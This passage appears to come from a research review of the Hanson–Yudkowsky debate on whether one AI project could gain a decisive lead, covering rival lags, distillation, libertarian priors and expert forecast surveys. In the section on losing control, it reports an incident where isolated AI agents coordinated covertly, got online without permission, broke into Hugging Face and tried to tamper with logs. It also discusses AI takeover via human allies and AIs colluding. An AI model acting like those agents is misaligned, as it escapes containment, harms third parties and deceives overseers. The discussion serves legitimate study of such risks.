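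In Kokotajlo's illustration, the leader is six months ahead, which he says would be like a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. By his own multipliers, it would be like a lead of 5 to 50 years, and it would reach 30 years only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as it was then. His conclusion could still be right, but a six-month lead is less decisive than he suggests.

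Kokotajlo also answers Hanson's question about how one project could out-innovate the world. He argues that it wouldn't have to, because every project can use published discoveries as well as its own secrets. Suppose the world publishes 1,000 advances in a year, the leader makes 100 more in secret, and the second project makes 90. The leader then has 1,100 advances to use and its rival has 1,090. The leader can stay ahead without out-innovating the world, but a 1% lead wouldn't let it conquer anyone. For that, its secret advances would have to be far more valuable than the published ones or, as Kokotajlo expects, speed up its later research.

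He also expects leaks to speed up much less than research, because leaks depend on people. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, but still took four years longer than the US to build its own. But an AI model may be easier to steal than a bomb. A spy with bomb designs still needs plutonium and factories, while someone who steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) can run a copy on any large enough set of chips.

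### How far apart are the leaders?

No company has kept a clear lead in public tests. First place on Epoch AI's capabilities index changed hands four times between OpenAI and Google from August 2025 to March 2026, ending with OpenAI. The new leader was never more than 3.5 points ahead of the old one, and the uncertainty range for a single score covers about ten points. By late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first on a different ranking.

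Companies further behind have also kept up fairly well. Many of them release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Several organisations have estimated the time lag between these models and the best closed ones. They include the research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight models*; the American and British government testing bodies, CAISI and AISI; and the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

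| Source | What it compared with the leading models | Date | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, many abilities | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, many abilities | May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | China's DeepSeek V4 Pro, many abilities | April 2026 | 8 months |
| AISI | Open-weight models, cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
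| 80,000 Hours | China's best models, many abilities | December 2026 | 6.5 months |

These estimates overlap because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. They also depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably more reliable.

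Headlines about America's AI lead have changed much more than measurements of it. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (July 2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at one kind of programming. But a joint American and British government assessment, described by CFR, put Kimi K3 about six months behind in cybersecurity. That figure is imprecise because CAISI tested the model's cyber abilities with only one set of 41 tasks.

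Four months later, Tom's Hardware warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap between Chinese and American models might grow to nine months. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model scored 47, though the firm had just changed its method in a way that hurt Chinese models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

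### How rivals keep up

A gap of half a year is surprisingly small, given that 80,000 Hours estimates the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculated that this difference alone should put American models about 13 months ahead. It attributed the missing half of that lead to distillation, which CNAS (2026), another think tank, describes as sending prompts to one company's model and using the answers to train another.

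Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Wildeford reports in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that MiniMax alone accounted for over 13 million exchanges with Claude. Several leading Chinese companies deny that their progress came from distillation. They have made important discoveries of their own and learned from published research, so distillation may explain less of the missing gap than the Institute for Progress suggests.

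Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the main ways knowledge spreads:

- **Published work and hints.** A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, several competitors made their own within months.
- **Staff moves.** Researchers take what they know to new employers, but they move in both directions, and the richest companies can pay the most. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites a study of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions. Staff moves therefore probably do more to equalise American companies than to help China.
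- **Distillation.** Epoch AI's tentative guess is that it lets a company match a rival's broad abilities with several times less computing power, but not ten times less.

The success of distillation undermines Yudkowsky's argument that one AI would win because AIs have trouble sharing what they learn. A company can distil a rival's model by training its own on the rival model's answers, without understanding how that model stores its knowledge.

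However, a company that relies on copying will usually stay behind. If a training run takes three months, the leader has three more months to improve before the copy is ready. Distillation also works only while the leader lets outsiders use its best model, so today's gap could grow if the leader stopped selling access.

### What favours concentration?

The cost of computing power is the clearest reason AI development might become concentrated in a few organisations. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release in 2023. Few organisations can afford to compete at that level. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies,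 compared with a changing group of dozens in China.

No company owns most of the world's chips. An older estimate from the AI Futures Project gave Google about 15% of advanced computing power, OpenAI between 5% and 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. The group argued that the computing power available to a single project matters more than a country's total. China could therefore catch up, or even lead, if it pooled its chips better than the United States did. A merger or a government order could shift this balance much faster than building new chip factories.

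Companies also use new models internally before they release them. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research this way without outsiders noticing. Its best model would speed up the company's research while competitors could not buy or distil it. Epoch AI thinks this could widen the gap between companies even if their shares of computing power stayed the same.

But a company that keeps its best model secret gives up revenue it needs to buy more chips. In 2019, Kokotajlo expected investors or governments to fund leading projects that had stopped selling, pointing out that DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year. Investors would find it much harder to cover today's costs without customers, so a long period of secrecy now seems most likely under a government.

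Bostrom thought that a state expecting an intelligence explosion would want to monitor the leading projects or take them over. So far the American government has done much less. It restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of some closed models. Anthropic argues that stricter export controls and action against distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, so its estimate warrants some caution.

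A larger lead could allow more time for safety work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as they are ahead. But when Qian asked people in Washington how big a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. If democracies always want a bigger lead, they will never use it to slow down.

Trying for a decisive lead could also start a war. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. If both are true, a state about to lose the race has a strong reason to attack or sabotage the leader before it finishes. This argument is persuasive if rivals can see how close the leader is, but weaker if the decisive progress happens inside a company's data centres without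 the rivals knowing.

### Losing control without a single winner

People could also lose control to several AIs that never merge into one. Colonial history is the usual comparison. Kokotajlo notes that a handful of great powers divided up most of the world even though they kept one another in check, and their competition did little to protect the people they colonized.

Grace's readers argued about a more specific case, the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru. One of them noted that a few hundred men had twice defeated empires of millions. Others objected that disease had killed much of the population and that many local people had joined the Spanish side. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find human allies too, and that an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with an AI advising one of them and ending up in charge.

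AI agents have already cooperated in ways their developers didn't intend. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI ran roughly 1,200 agents on cybersecurity tests, isolated from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They then tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The incident shows that attempts to keep agents apart can fail. But the agents all belonged to one company and had similar tasks, so it is only weak evidence that AIs from competing companies would cooperate against people.

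Whether AIs would conspire would depend on what they wanted and whether they could trust one another. Companies train their models on similar data with similar methods, which could give the models similar flaws. But an AI with different goals might gain more by exposing a plot than by joining it. In a 2007 talk that one of Grace's readers transcribed, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro proposed a society of many AIs and people under a shared constitution. People would be too slow to monitor the AIs, so the AIs would monitor one another. This could work if most of them wanted to uphold the rules, but adding more AIs wouldn't help if they all had the same flaw.

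A government could gain lasting power without an intelligence explosion or a lead over other countries. Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, and any of them can refuse an order. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the main functions of a state would reduce the number of people whose support a ruler needs. For many of these jobs, an AI would only have to be about as capable as the person it replaced.

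A permanent dictatorship in one country wouldn't be a singleton, because other states would still be independent. According to Bostrom, when one state goes bad, others can limit the damage by overtaking it economically, invading it, taking in people who leave or showing its citizens a better way to live. These checks would be much weaker if several large states automated their governments in the same way.

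### How well has Hanson's expectation held up?

Hanson expected the gains from AI to spread among competitors, and on the whole they have. No small project has surged ahead of the world. Leads last months because rivals copy new methods and train on one another's outputs, and a country with a sixteenth of the computing power has stayed about half a year behind. Several factors that Hanson thought would shrink a winner's lead, including information leaks and shared designs, have done so.

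We can't tell from the record whether rivals would keep catching up during an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues calculated in September 2026 that AI progress was probably not yet accelerating by itself, so rivals have only had to copy a leader moving at a speed that people and chip factories could sustain.

The gains have also spread less evenly than Hanson's picture of many firms growing together suggests. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, though their models are only months behind. Some of the gains have spread through copying that the leaders are trying to stop, whereas Hanson emphasised trade and shared standards.

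In Hanson's account of the Industrial Revolution, the countries of Western Europe got ahead together. This may be the best guide to how a lead in AI would develop. A few companies in the United States and China could similarly pull away from the rest of the world without any one of them defeating the others.

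## Do libertarian priors explain the scepticism?

Free-market views explain some of the scepticism about foom, but probably not much of it. The clearest evidence is one sentence by Caplan, which is about who would build a dangerous AI, not how fast AI would improve. Many sceptics aren't libertarians, and Yudkowsky has described himself as close to being one.

A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before looking at the evidence specific to it. Someone with a libertarian prior starts out expecting dispersed competition to outperform central control, and sees governments as the main danger. They would therefore think it unlikely that any central planner, human or machine, could do better than an economy of millions of competing firms.

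A low prior can matter more than the arguments that follow. Suppose two people agree that the technical evidence is four times as likely if a single AI will take over as it is if none will. If one started at 1% and the other at 10%, the first should move to about 4% and the second to about 31%. To judge whether that gap is reasonable, we need to know why they started at 1% and 10%.

### Caplan's reply to Yudkowsky

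Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, is openly libertarian. In March 2016, he replied on Econlib to four statements from Yudkowsky, who wanted to know which of them Caplan denied.

| Yudkowsky's statement | Caplan's answer |
|---|---|
| Intelligence can serve any goal, so AIs aren't automatically nice | Agreed that they aren't automatically nice, but found the rest too full of jargon to judge |
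| An AI can hurt people without hating them, because most goals give it reasons to gain resources and hide its plans | Agreed |
| AI could plausibly gain ability very rapidly, or end up far ahead of people | Disagreed, and said Hanson had won the foom debate |
| Unfriendly AI is therefore a critical problem | Disagreed |

On the last point, he wrote that AIs not being automatically nice was a flimsy reason to worry, since no species or group is. He found it plausible that some AIs would be dangerous, "though only because many governments will create un-nice AIs on purpose". That scared him no more than the un-nice governments we already have. A greater role for AI made him a little less worried, because human error and passion have played such a large part in nuclear politics.

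This answer fits badly with his second one. A reader pointed out that if most goals give an AI reasons to grab resources and deceive its makers, someone could build a dangerous AI by accident, without a malevolent government. Another reader added that every large program has bugs. Caplan might say that an accidental AI would be too weak to matter, since he doesn't expect rapid gains. But he didn't explain why he wrote "only", so we can't tell whether it came from his view of AI or his view of governments.

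Hanson had warned about something similar in a 2008 post that he and Yudkowsky reprinted. People react more strongly to harm from bad intentions than to accidental harm, and he expected this bias to distort their thinking about the future. Yudkowsky agreed, and complained that people kept asking him about terrorists building an AI when he was worried about well-meaning projects.

Caplan gave no political reason for doubting a fast takeoff. He sided with Hanson and added that he'd be grateful to have self-driving cars before his younger son was old enough to drive, which was ten years away. Because he mostly relied on Hanson's arguments, his agreement adds little independent evidence.

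*AI Regulation is Unsafe*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses a similar distrust of government. It describes governments as poor stewards of AI risk, partly because they have incentives to protect small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense. This is an argument about policy, so someone could accept it and still expect an AI to take over within a week.

### Central power in the 2008 debate

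Hanson's main objection to a local takeoff is older than his debate with Yudkowsky. Hanson (2001), in *Dreams of Autarky*, argued that futurists underestimate how much people depend on one another. He suggested that they unconsciously picture the future as a self-sufficient tribe, like the ones our ancestors lived in. He gave six examples:

- space colonies that need almost nothing from Earth
- small factories that can make nearly anything, including copies of themselves
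- a single program with enough common sense to pass for a person in conversation
- a local takeoff
- private law, in which people choose between competing legal services
- digital credentials that let people keep their dealings with others separate and private

He argued against all of them that people are unlikely to give up the worldwide division of labour, because it has made them rich.

Hanson's argument is partly a free-market one. He said that people restrict foreign trade because they don't realise how much of their wealth depends on it. But he also doubted private law and digital credentials, both favourite libertarian ideas, for the same reason that he doubted a local takeoff. He thought it reasonable to fear that private legal services would collude and divide up territory, as private protection agencies often have. It would be odd for him to include private law and digital credentials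 if he were mainly defending his politics.

His argument has a mixed record. Nobody has built a self-sufficient space colony or a factory that can make any product, and private law is still marginal. But he also suspected that software would be collectively much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to make a single module that could pass for human. Chatbots can now pass for human, although companies needed chips from around the world and text from millions of people to make them.

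The most libertarian passage in the 2008 exchange is in Hanson's post *Total Tech Wars*. He wrote that every new technology creates winners and losers, so anyone can describe it as a war. He added that a total war exists once any substantial group believes in it. He wanted companies to seek profits within "systems of peace and property". He also complained that governments had wasted money on many projects because they believed their region had to win some technology race. He thought governments were bad at guessing which races they could win and overestimated the advantage of being first.

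Most of that post is about how people should behave, so it provides little evidence about what AI will do. Yudkowsky replied that whether the outcome is winner-take-all depends on the technology, and that saying so "is not a moral stance". Hanson then asked for an argument that AI is much more winner-take-all than any earlier technology, which is a fair request whatever his politics.

Yudkowsky expressed stronger feelings about central power than Hanson did. In *Singletons Rule OK*, he called a future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent". He feared that powerful agents would waste most of the universe's resources on seizing and defending territory, and that nobody could stop a sadist from torturing captive minds. If AI improved too slowly to take over, he hoped that uploaded human minds would set up a central constitution under majority control. So he wanted some kind of global authority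 whether or not foom happened.

Yudkowsky guessed that Hanson disliked singletons as much as Yudkowsky disliked the alternative. Hanson answered that people might want a singleton if they could choose what kind it was. He was concerned about the war it might take to create one.

Yudkowsky also asked Hanson what he would do if a winner-take-all scenario were true. The idea is that people judge an unwelcome claim more fairly once they have worked out how they would live with it. Hanson said he would fight in a total war if he knew he was in one, and later that he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition. In another reply, he imagined a dozen people standing around a ring that would make its owner all-powerful. If they couldn't make a deal and he thought he would use the ring better than whoever was about to grab it, he said he would take it, think very carefully and ask for advice.

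Hanson approved of Yudkowsky's planning for such a situation, but he thought it was unlikely and worried that people who overestimated its likelihood would neglect other problems. He therefore kept his preferences fairly separate from his forecast, though his politics could still have influenced him without his noticing.

If libertarian priors influenced Hanson's scepticism, the influence probably shows most in what he expects after takeoff. He thinks AIs would preserve legal institutions because they would need them to keep the peace among themselves, and that this would protect people too. Yudkowsky thinks AIs could easily coordinate to cut people out of the legal system. Trust in property rights could make Hanson's view seem more plausible. But he isn't dogmatic about property, since he wrote in the same exchange that future societies wouldn't enforce property rights that gave almost all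 income to a few people.

### Hayek's argument, applied to AI

The part of a libertarian prior that counts as evidence comes largely from the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek. In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, he argued that no central planner could gather the knowledge an economy runs on, because much of it, such as which ship has spare room this week, is local and soon out of date. Prices let people act on this knowledge without collecting it in one place. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and people all over the world use less tin without knowing about the mine.

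The record of central planning supports him. Planned economies generally supplied their people much worse than market economies did. But the planners were human, and an AI might not share all of their problems:

| Why human planners fail | Would an AI have the same problem? |
|---|---|
| They can't do enough calculations | Much less, given enough chips |
| They can't be everywhere to see local conditions | Less, because it could run copies of itself in many places |
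| Subordinates hide information from them | Perhaps less, if its copies share its goals |
| Nobody knows which new idea will work until someone tries it | Yes, though it might need fewer trials |
| The economy keeps changing in response to the plan | Yes, and more so if everyone else has AI too |

Soviet factory managers often understated what they could produce to get easier targets from planners. In a related argument in 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI could watch all its investments at once and inspect its advisers' source code. One of Caplan's readers applied the same idea to governments, arguing that repressive ones tend to be less smart because they suppress information, and so are less dangerous than a superintelligent AI.

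The last row of the table is the best reply to Yudkowsky. As Hanson wrote in 2001, small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but so are small groups that trade with everyone else. A planner with today's best AI might be able to run the economy of 1950, but the economy it would actually face would be full of other AIs and much harder to predict.

Hayek's argument gives us more reason to doubt that one project could outgrow the world economy than to doubt that it could overpower a government. It explains why a central planner would struggle to run an economy well, but seizing power doesn't require running one well. The Soviet Union was bad at supplying consumer goods, yet it built nuclear weapons and launched the first satellite.

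The argument against central planning also doesn't apply neatly to AI companies. They are competing private firms, but each plans its own research centrally. If one company won the race by building a better product, that would be a market outcome. A libertarian who doubts this would happen must be relying on the belief that no company can stay that far ahead of its competitors for long, not on the failures of Soviet planning.

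Hanson's point that useful tools need thousands of small insights from many people is similar to Hayek's point about dispersed knowledge. Someone who lowers their estimate of the odds of a single dominant AI because of Hayek, then lowers it again by the same amount because of Hanson, is counting much of the same evidence twice.

The rest of a libertarian prior is preference, and disliking an outcome doesn't make it less likely. Bostrom defines a singleton by how much power it has, not by whether anyone would like it. Disliking the idea can be a reason to look harder for warning signs. Compact argues that AI puts classical liberals in an awkward position, because many people in the industry believe they are building an instrument of world government. If those people are right, leaving the market alone could produce the central power that classical liberals fear most.

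### Do people's politics predict their forecasts?

If libertarian views caused the scepticism, we would expect libertarians to doubt a fast takeoff more than other people do. Yudkowsky is the most obvious exception. In a 2011 essay for Cato Unbound, the online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, he called himself a "government-distrusting minarchist", citing governments' long history of incompetence, indifference and malevolence. A minarchist wants the state to do little more than run the police, courts and armed forces.

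Distrust of government could make foom seem more likely, because someone who thinks governments are incompetent has less reason to expect them to notice a runaway project and stop it in time.

Dean Ball is a more complicated case. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, he calls himself a libertarian in most ways that matter for policy, but says his libertarianism is in permanent tension with his conservatism. He considers the state a "tragic necessity". According to Compact, he opposes almost all AI regulation, so the guardrails he supports are an exception.

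| Person | Political views | View of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Caplan | Libertarian | Rejects foom |
| Hanson | Critics often class him as a libertarian | Expects very fast growth but not a single winner |
| Yudkowsky | Called himself a minarchist in 2011 | Expects a fast takeoff with a single winner |
| Ball | Libertarian and conservative | Thinks a singleton is unlikely but takes catastrophic risk seriously |
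| Acemoglu | Wants governments to do more to steer technology | Expected AI to add little to productivity over ten years |

Acemoglu is very critical of leaving technology to the market, and his forecast, though narrower than foom, didn't depend on trusting competition. Jones relies on bottlenecks, and Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the slow adoption of new technology. None of these arguments requires libertarian politics. In 2008, Hanson wrote that the vast majority of AI researchers and growth economists would doubt growth as fast as Yudkowsky expected. He had no survey to support this, but if it was even roughly true, libertarians could have been only a small part of the opposition.

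This comparison still can't rule out that libertarian priors have some effect. Five well-known people are not a random sample, and a libertarian who publicly asks for AI regulation is probably unusually worried. To measure the effect, someone would have to ask many experts about their politics and their forecasts, then compare people with similar training. Training matters because studying economics may make someone both a libertarian and a sceptic, even if neither belief caused the other.

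Calling Hanson an economist also leaves out part of his background. His university page, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists master's degrees in physics and philosophy and nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. His view that software improves through many small advances could have come from his experience writing it.

### What might bias the other side?

The same suspicion applies to people who expect a fast takeoff. Hanson wrote in 2008 that Yudkowsky's scenario "seems quite flattering to Einstein wannabes", because it makes people with deep insights far more valuable than they have ever been. In *Two Visions of Heritage*, he contrasted his own dry account of small contributions with a grand story about a few heroes who create "a God to rule us all".

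Yudkowsky replied that this wasn't even a poor representation of his views. He said he found drama in the thought that his own ideas might be wrong and destroy the world, not in a battle between good and evil. He also wanted AI to give people more control over their own lives. His most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better than he did and tried to act on his behalf.

Still, he had several reasons to favour the conclusion. He thought a good singleton would be much better than a world without one, so his forecast was less contrary to his wishes than the word "minarchist" suggests. He had spent his career on the problem, and his institute depended on donors who thought it was important. The staff of AI companies have financial reasons too, since investors will pay more for a company that might soon build a superintelligence. But warnings that the product could kill everyone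 also invite regulation, so it isn't clear whether the staff's financial interests favour the conclusion overall.

Both men saw that this kind of argument could settle little. Yudkowsky suspected that emotion fuelled Hanson's side of the disagreement, and accepted that Hanson could suspect the same of him. He wrote that when two people trying to be rational argue about each other's rationality, the discussion "trails off into psychoanalysis and noise".

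### When the origin of a belief matters

A belief can have a bad origin and still be true. If Hanson doubted foom only because he disliked world government, foom could still be impossible, but we would need evidence other than his opinion to know that.

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, worked out when a prior's origin should make you doubt it. Suppose you inherited a gene for optimism and your sister, by chance, inherited one for pessimism. The genes had nothing to do with whether things would turn out well, so you have no reason to trust your outlook more than hers. More generally, he proved that rational people who agree closely enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors. As Hanson put it, you need some reason to think that the process that produced your prior was substantially better at tracking the truth than the one that produced other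 people's.

By this standard, a prior formed by studying planned economies deserves some weight, because those economies would have left a different record if central planning worked well. A prior absorbed from libertarian friends deserves much less, as does an expectation of foom absorbed from friends in the AI safety community. Yudkowsky is less willing to give up a belief because of its origin. He argues that every belief comes from an imperfect process and that justification has to stop somewhere. That is true, but Caplan could defend his own priors with the same argument.

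Where a belief comes from matters most when we have to take someone's word for it. Suppose an economist would reject foom 95% of the time if it weren't coming and 50% of the time if it were. Their rejection should cut our odds of foom roughly in half. But if their politics would lead them to reject it 90% of the time even if it were coming, their rejection should barely change our odds. We don't need to adjust for politics when we can check the argument ourselves. For example, anyone can measure how many months rivals take to catch up with a leading AI company, and the answer doesn't depend on Hanson's politics.

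People are more convincing when they reach a conclusion they don't welcome. After Ball co-wrote an article supporting guardrails, many of his former allies denounced him as a turncoat. He had good reason to keep quiet, so his concern about catastrophic risk deserves extra weight. His doubts about a singleton don't, because a classical liberal would be glad to find that one was unlikely.

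## What do surveys show about how experts divide?

In recent surveys, the typical expert expects AI to become much more capable within a few years, but forecasts only moderate economic change and assigns a modest probability to a sudden intelligence explosion. Experts' views vary widely, and they disagree more about what very capable AI would do than about when it will arrive. The results below include no forecast of whether one project would leave the rest of the world behind, which is what Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about most.

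### Growth forecasts

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The survey took about eight hours on average.

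Participants judged how likely each of three scenarios was to describe AI in 2030:

- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all of the freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and can compress years of research into months or even days.

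On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The AI experts gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 62%, almost the same as the economists' 61%.

Participants then forecast the average yearly growth of US GDP, first overall and then assuming the rapid scenario. These are the median answers:

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI | Typical 80% range for 2045–49, rapid AI |
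|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

At 3.5% a year, the economy doubles in 20 years instead of 28. That would make a big difference to living standards, but the United States grew faster than that between 1951 and 1973. Even the AI experts' median forecast is far below the world economic growth of about 19% a year that Christiano's "slow" takeoff would require, though a few of them forecast growth well above 10%.

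The economists' forecast is low even compared with models by economists who emphasise bottlenecks. In the faster of Jones and Tonetti's two simulations, growth reaches almost 10% in 2040, while people are still doing some of the work. The survey's design may explain part of the difference, because it displayed past growth figures prominently, and Karger and colleagues accept that participants may have stayed too close to them. The economists themselves mostly cited slow adoption, an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

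According to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the fifth of participants with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh those obstacles. Some doubted that US GDP would still be a useful measure, or even that the United States would still exist.

The summary calls the participants "leading economists", but the sample included only two from the study's category of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' results for experience and location, which made little difference. They couldn't adjust for how interested people already were in AI, which probably affects who will spend eight hours answering questions about it.

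The survey also gives some indirect evidence about whether politics drives these forecasts. About 57% of the public supported a government job guarantee, compared with 14% of the economists, yet the two groups' overall growth forecasts were nearly the same. Comparing individual economists would be a better test, and the survey's data should allow it.

### Is the disagreement about AI or about its effects?

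Tom Cunningham, who led the September 2026 calculation of how strongly AI speeds up its own development, argued in 2025 that forecasters largely agree about the economics and disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues concluded the opposite, that forecasters disagree mainly about the economics.

Suppose one economist expects growth of 2.5% and another expects 4%. They might agree about what rapid AI progress would do to the economy but disagree about how likely it is. Or they might give it the same odds but disagree about its effects. Participants had given both the odds of each scenario and their growth forecasts, so Karger and colleagues could estimate how much each kind of disagreement contributed to the total variation in the economists' forecasts:

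| Source of variation in growth forecasts | Share for 2030 | Share for 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI progress | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth at a given level of AI progress | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about AI progress | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about AI progress | 0.3% | 0.3% |

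Disagreement about AI's effects mattered dozens of times more than disagreement about its progress. Both mattered much less than the uncertainty of individual economists, most of whom considered a wide range of growth rates plausible.

The result is less surprising given that the typical economist expected growth by 2030 to be only 0.7 percentage points higher in the rapid scenario than in the moderate one, and 1.3 points higher than in the slow one. Disagreement about the odds of rapid progress therefore has little effect on overall growth forecasts. The middle half of economists put those odds between 7% and 20%, and moving from one end of that range to the other would change a forecast by less than 0.2 points. By comparison, the middle half of forecasts for growth under rapid progress ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%.

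This helps explain why economists disagree with one another, but it explains less about why most of them disagree with someone who expects superintelligence within two years. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not represent people with the most extreme views of AI progress. The rapid scenario was also so broad that one participant might have imagined AI slightly better than most workers, while another imagined AI vastly more intelligent than any person. The calculation would count the gap between their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this rarely happened, because participants' written explanations described broadly similar technology. The scenario's breadth is a bigger problem for the debate about takeoff, because it includes everything from AI that does office work very well to foom.

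A separate panel of experts surveyed in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario higher odds but made about the same economic forecasts. This supports the main finding, although the two samples contained different people.

### Would AI research speed up?

METR (2025) found a similar division in a small pilot survey that it ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. Ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The experts' median was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%.

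The survey measured progress by "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. For example, training a model with twice as much computing power and algorithms twice as efficient counts as a fourfold increase. A threefold acceleration meant that effective compute would grow as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Chan and colleagues use a much higher standard for an intelligence explosion.

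When both groups assumed that AI had already outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, close to the experts' median, which hardly changed, at 20.5%. But for each of four extreme events that might follow, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Even assuming that AI progress became ten times as fast didn't close that gap.

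There were only 18 participants, so replacing one or two could have changed these medians noticeably, and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science. Later evidence makes the superforecasters' 8% look low, since METR's November 2026 estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranged up to threefold. That estimate covered one company and used a different measure and starting period, so it doesn't show that the threefold acceleration has happened.

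### What AI researchers have said since 2012

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about an intelligence explosion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the answers from 2016, 2022 and 2023. Respondents considered the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

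The surveys also asked what would happen after "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In all three years, the median researcher gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster within two years of that point, and an 80% chance within 30 years. The median estimate of the chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all jobs was 10% within two years and 50% to 60% within 30.

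These answers hardly changed after ChatGPT appeared, even though the expected date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Like the economists, the researchers seem to have judged what advanced AI would do separately from when it would arrive.

The 10% figure is the closest these surveys come to measuring belief in a fast takeoff, but the question could fail to capture one. Its two-year period begins only with high-level machine intelligence, which has to be better than people at physical work too. If AI automated AI research several years before it could do every other job, most of an intelligence explosion might be over before the two years began. Also, each question about an explosion got answers from only about 300 of the 2,778 researchers who took part in 2023.

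Researchers can describe the same numbers quite differently. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first survey, described explosive progress as "possible but improbable". Grace and colleagues wrote that the median researcher didn't expect a rapid acceleration but gave it "substantial credence". The median probabilities for the first two years were identical.

In a fourth survey, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence again moved earlier, to 2042. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power also doubled, from 5% to 10%. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because AI Impacts finds participants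 through academic publications and those companies now publish less.

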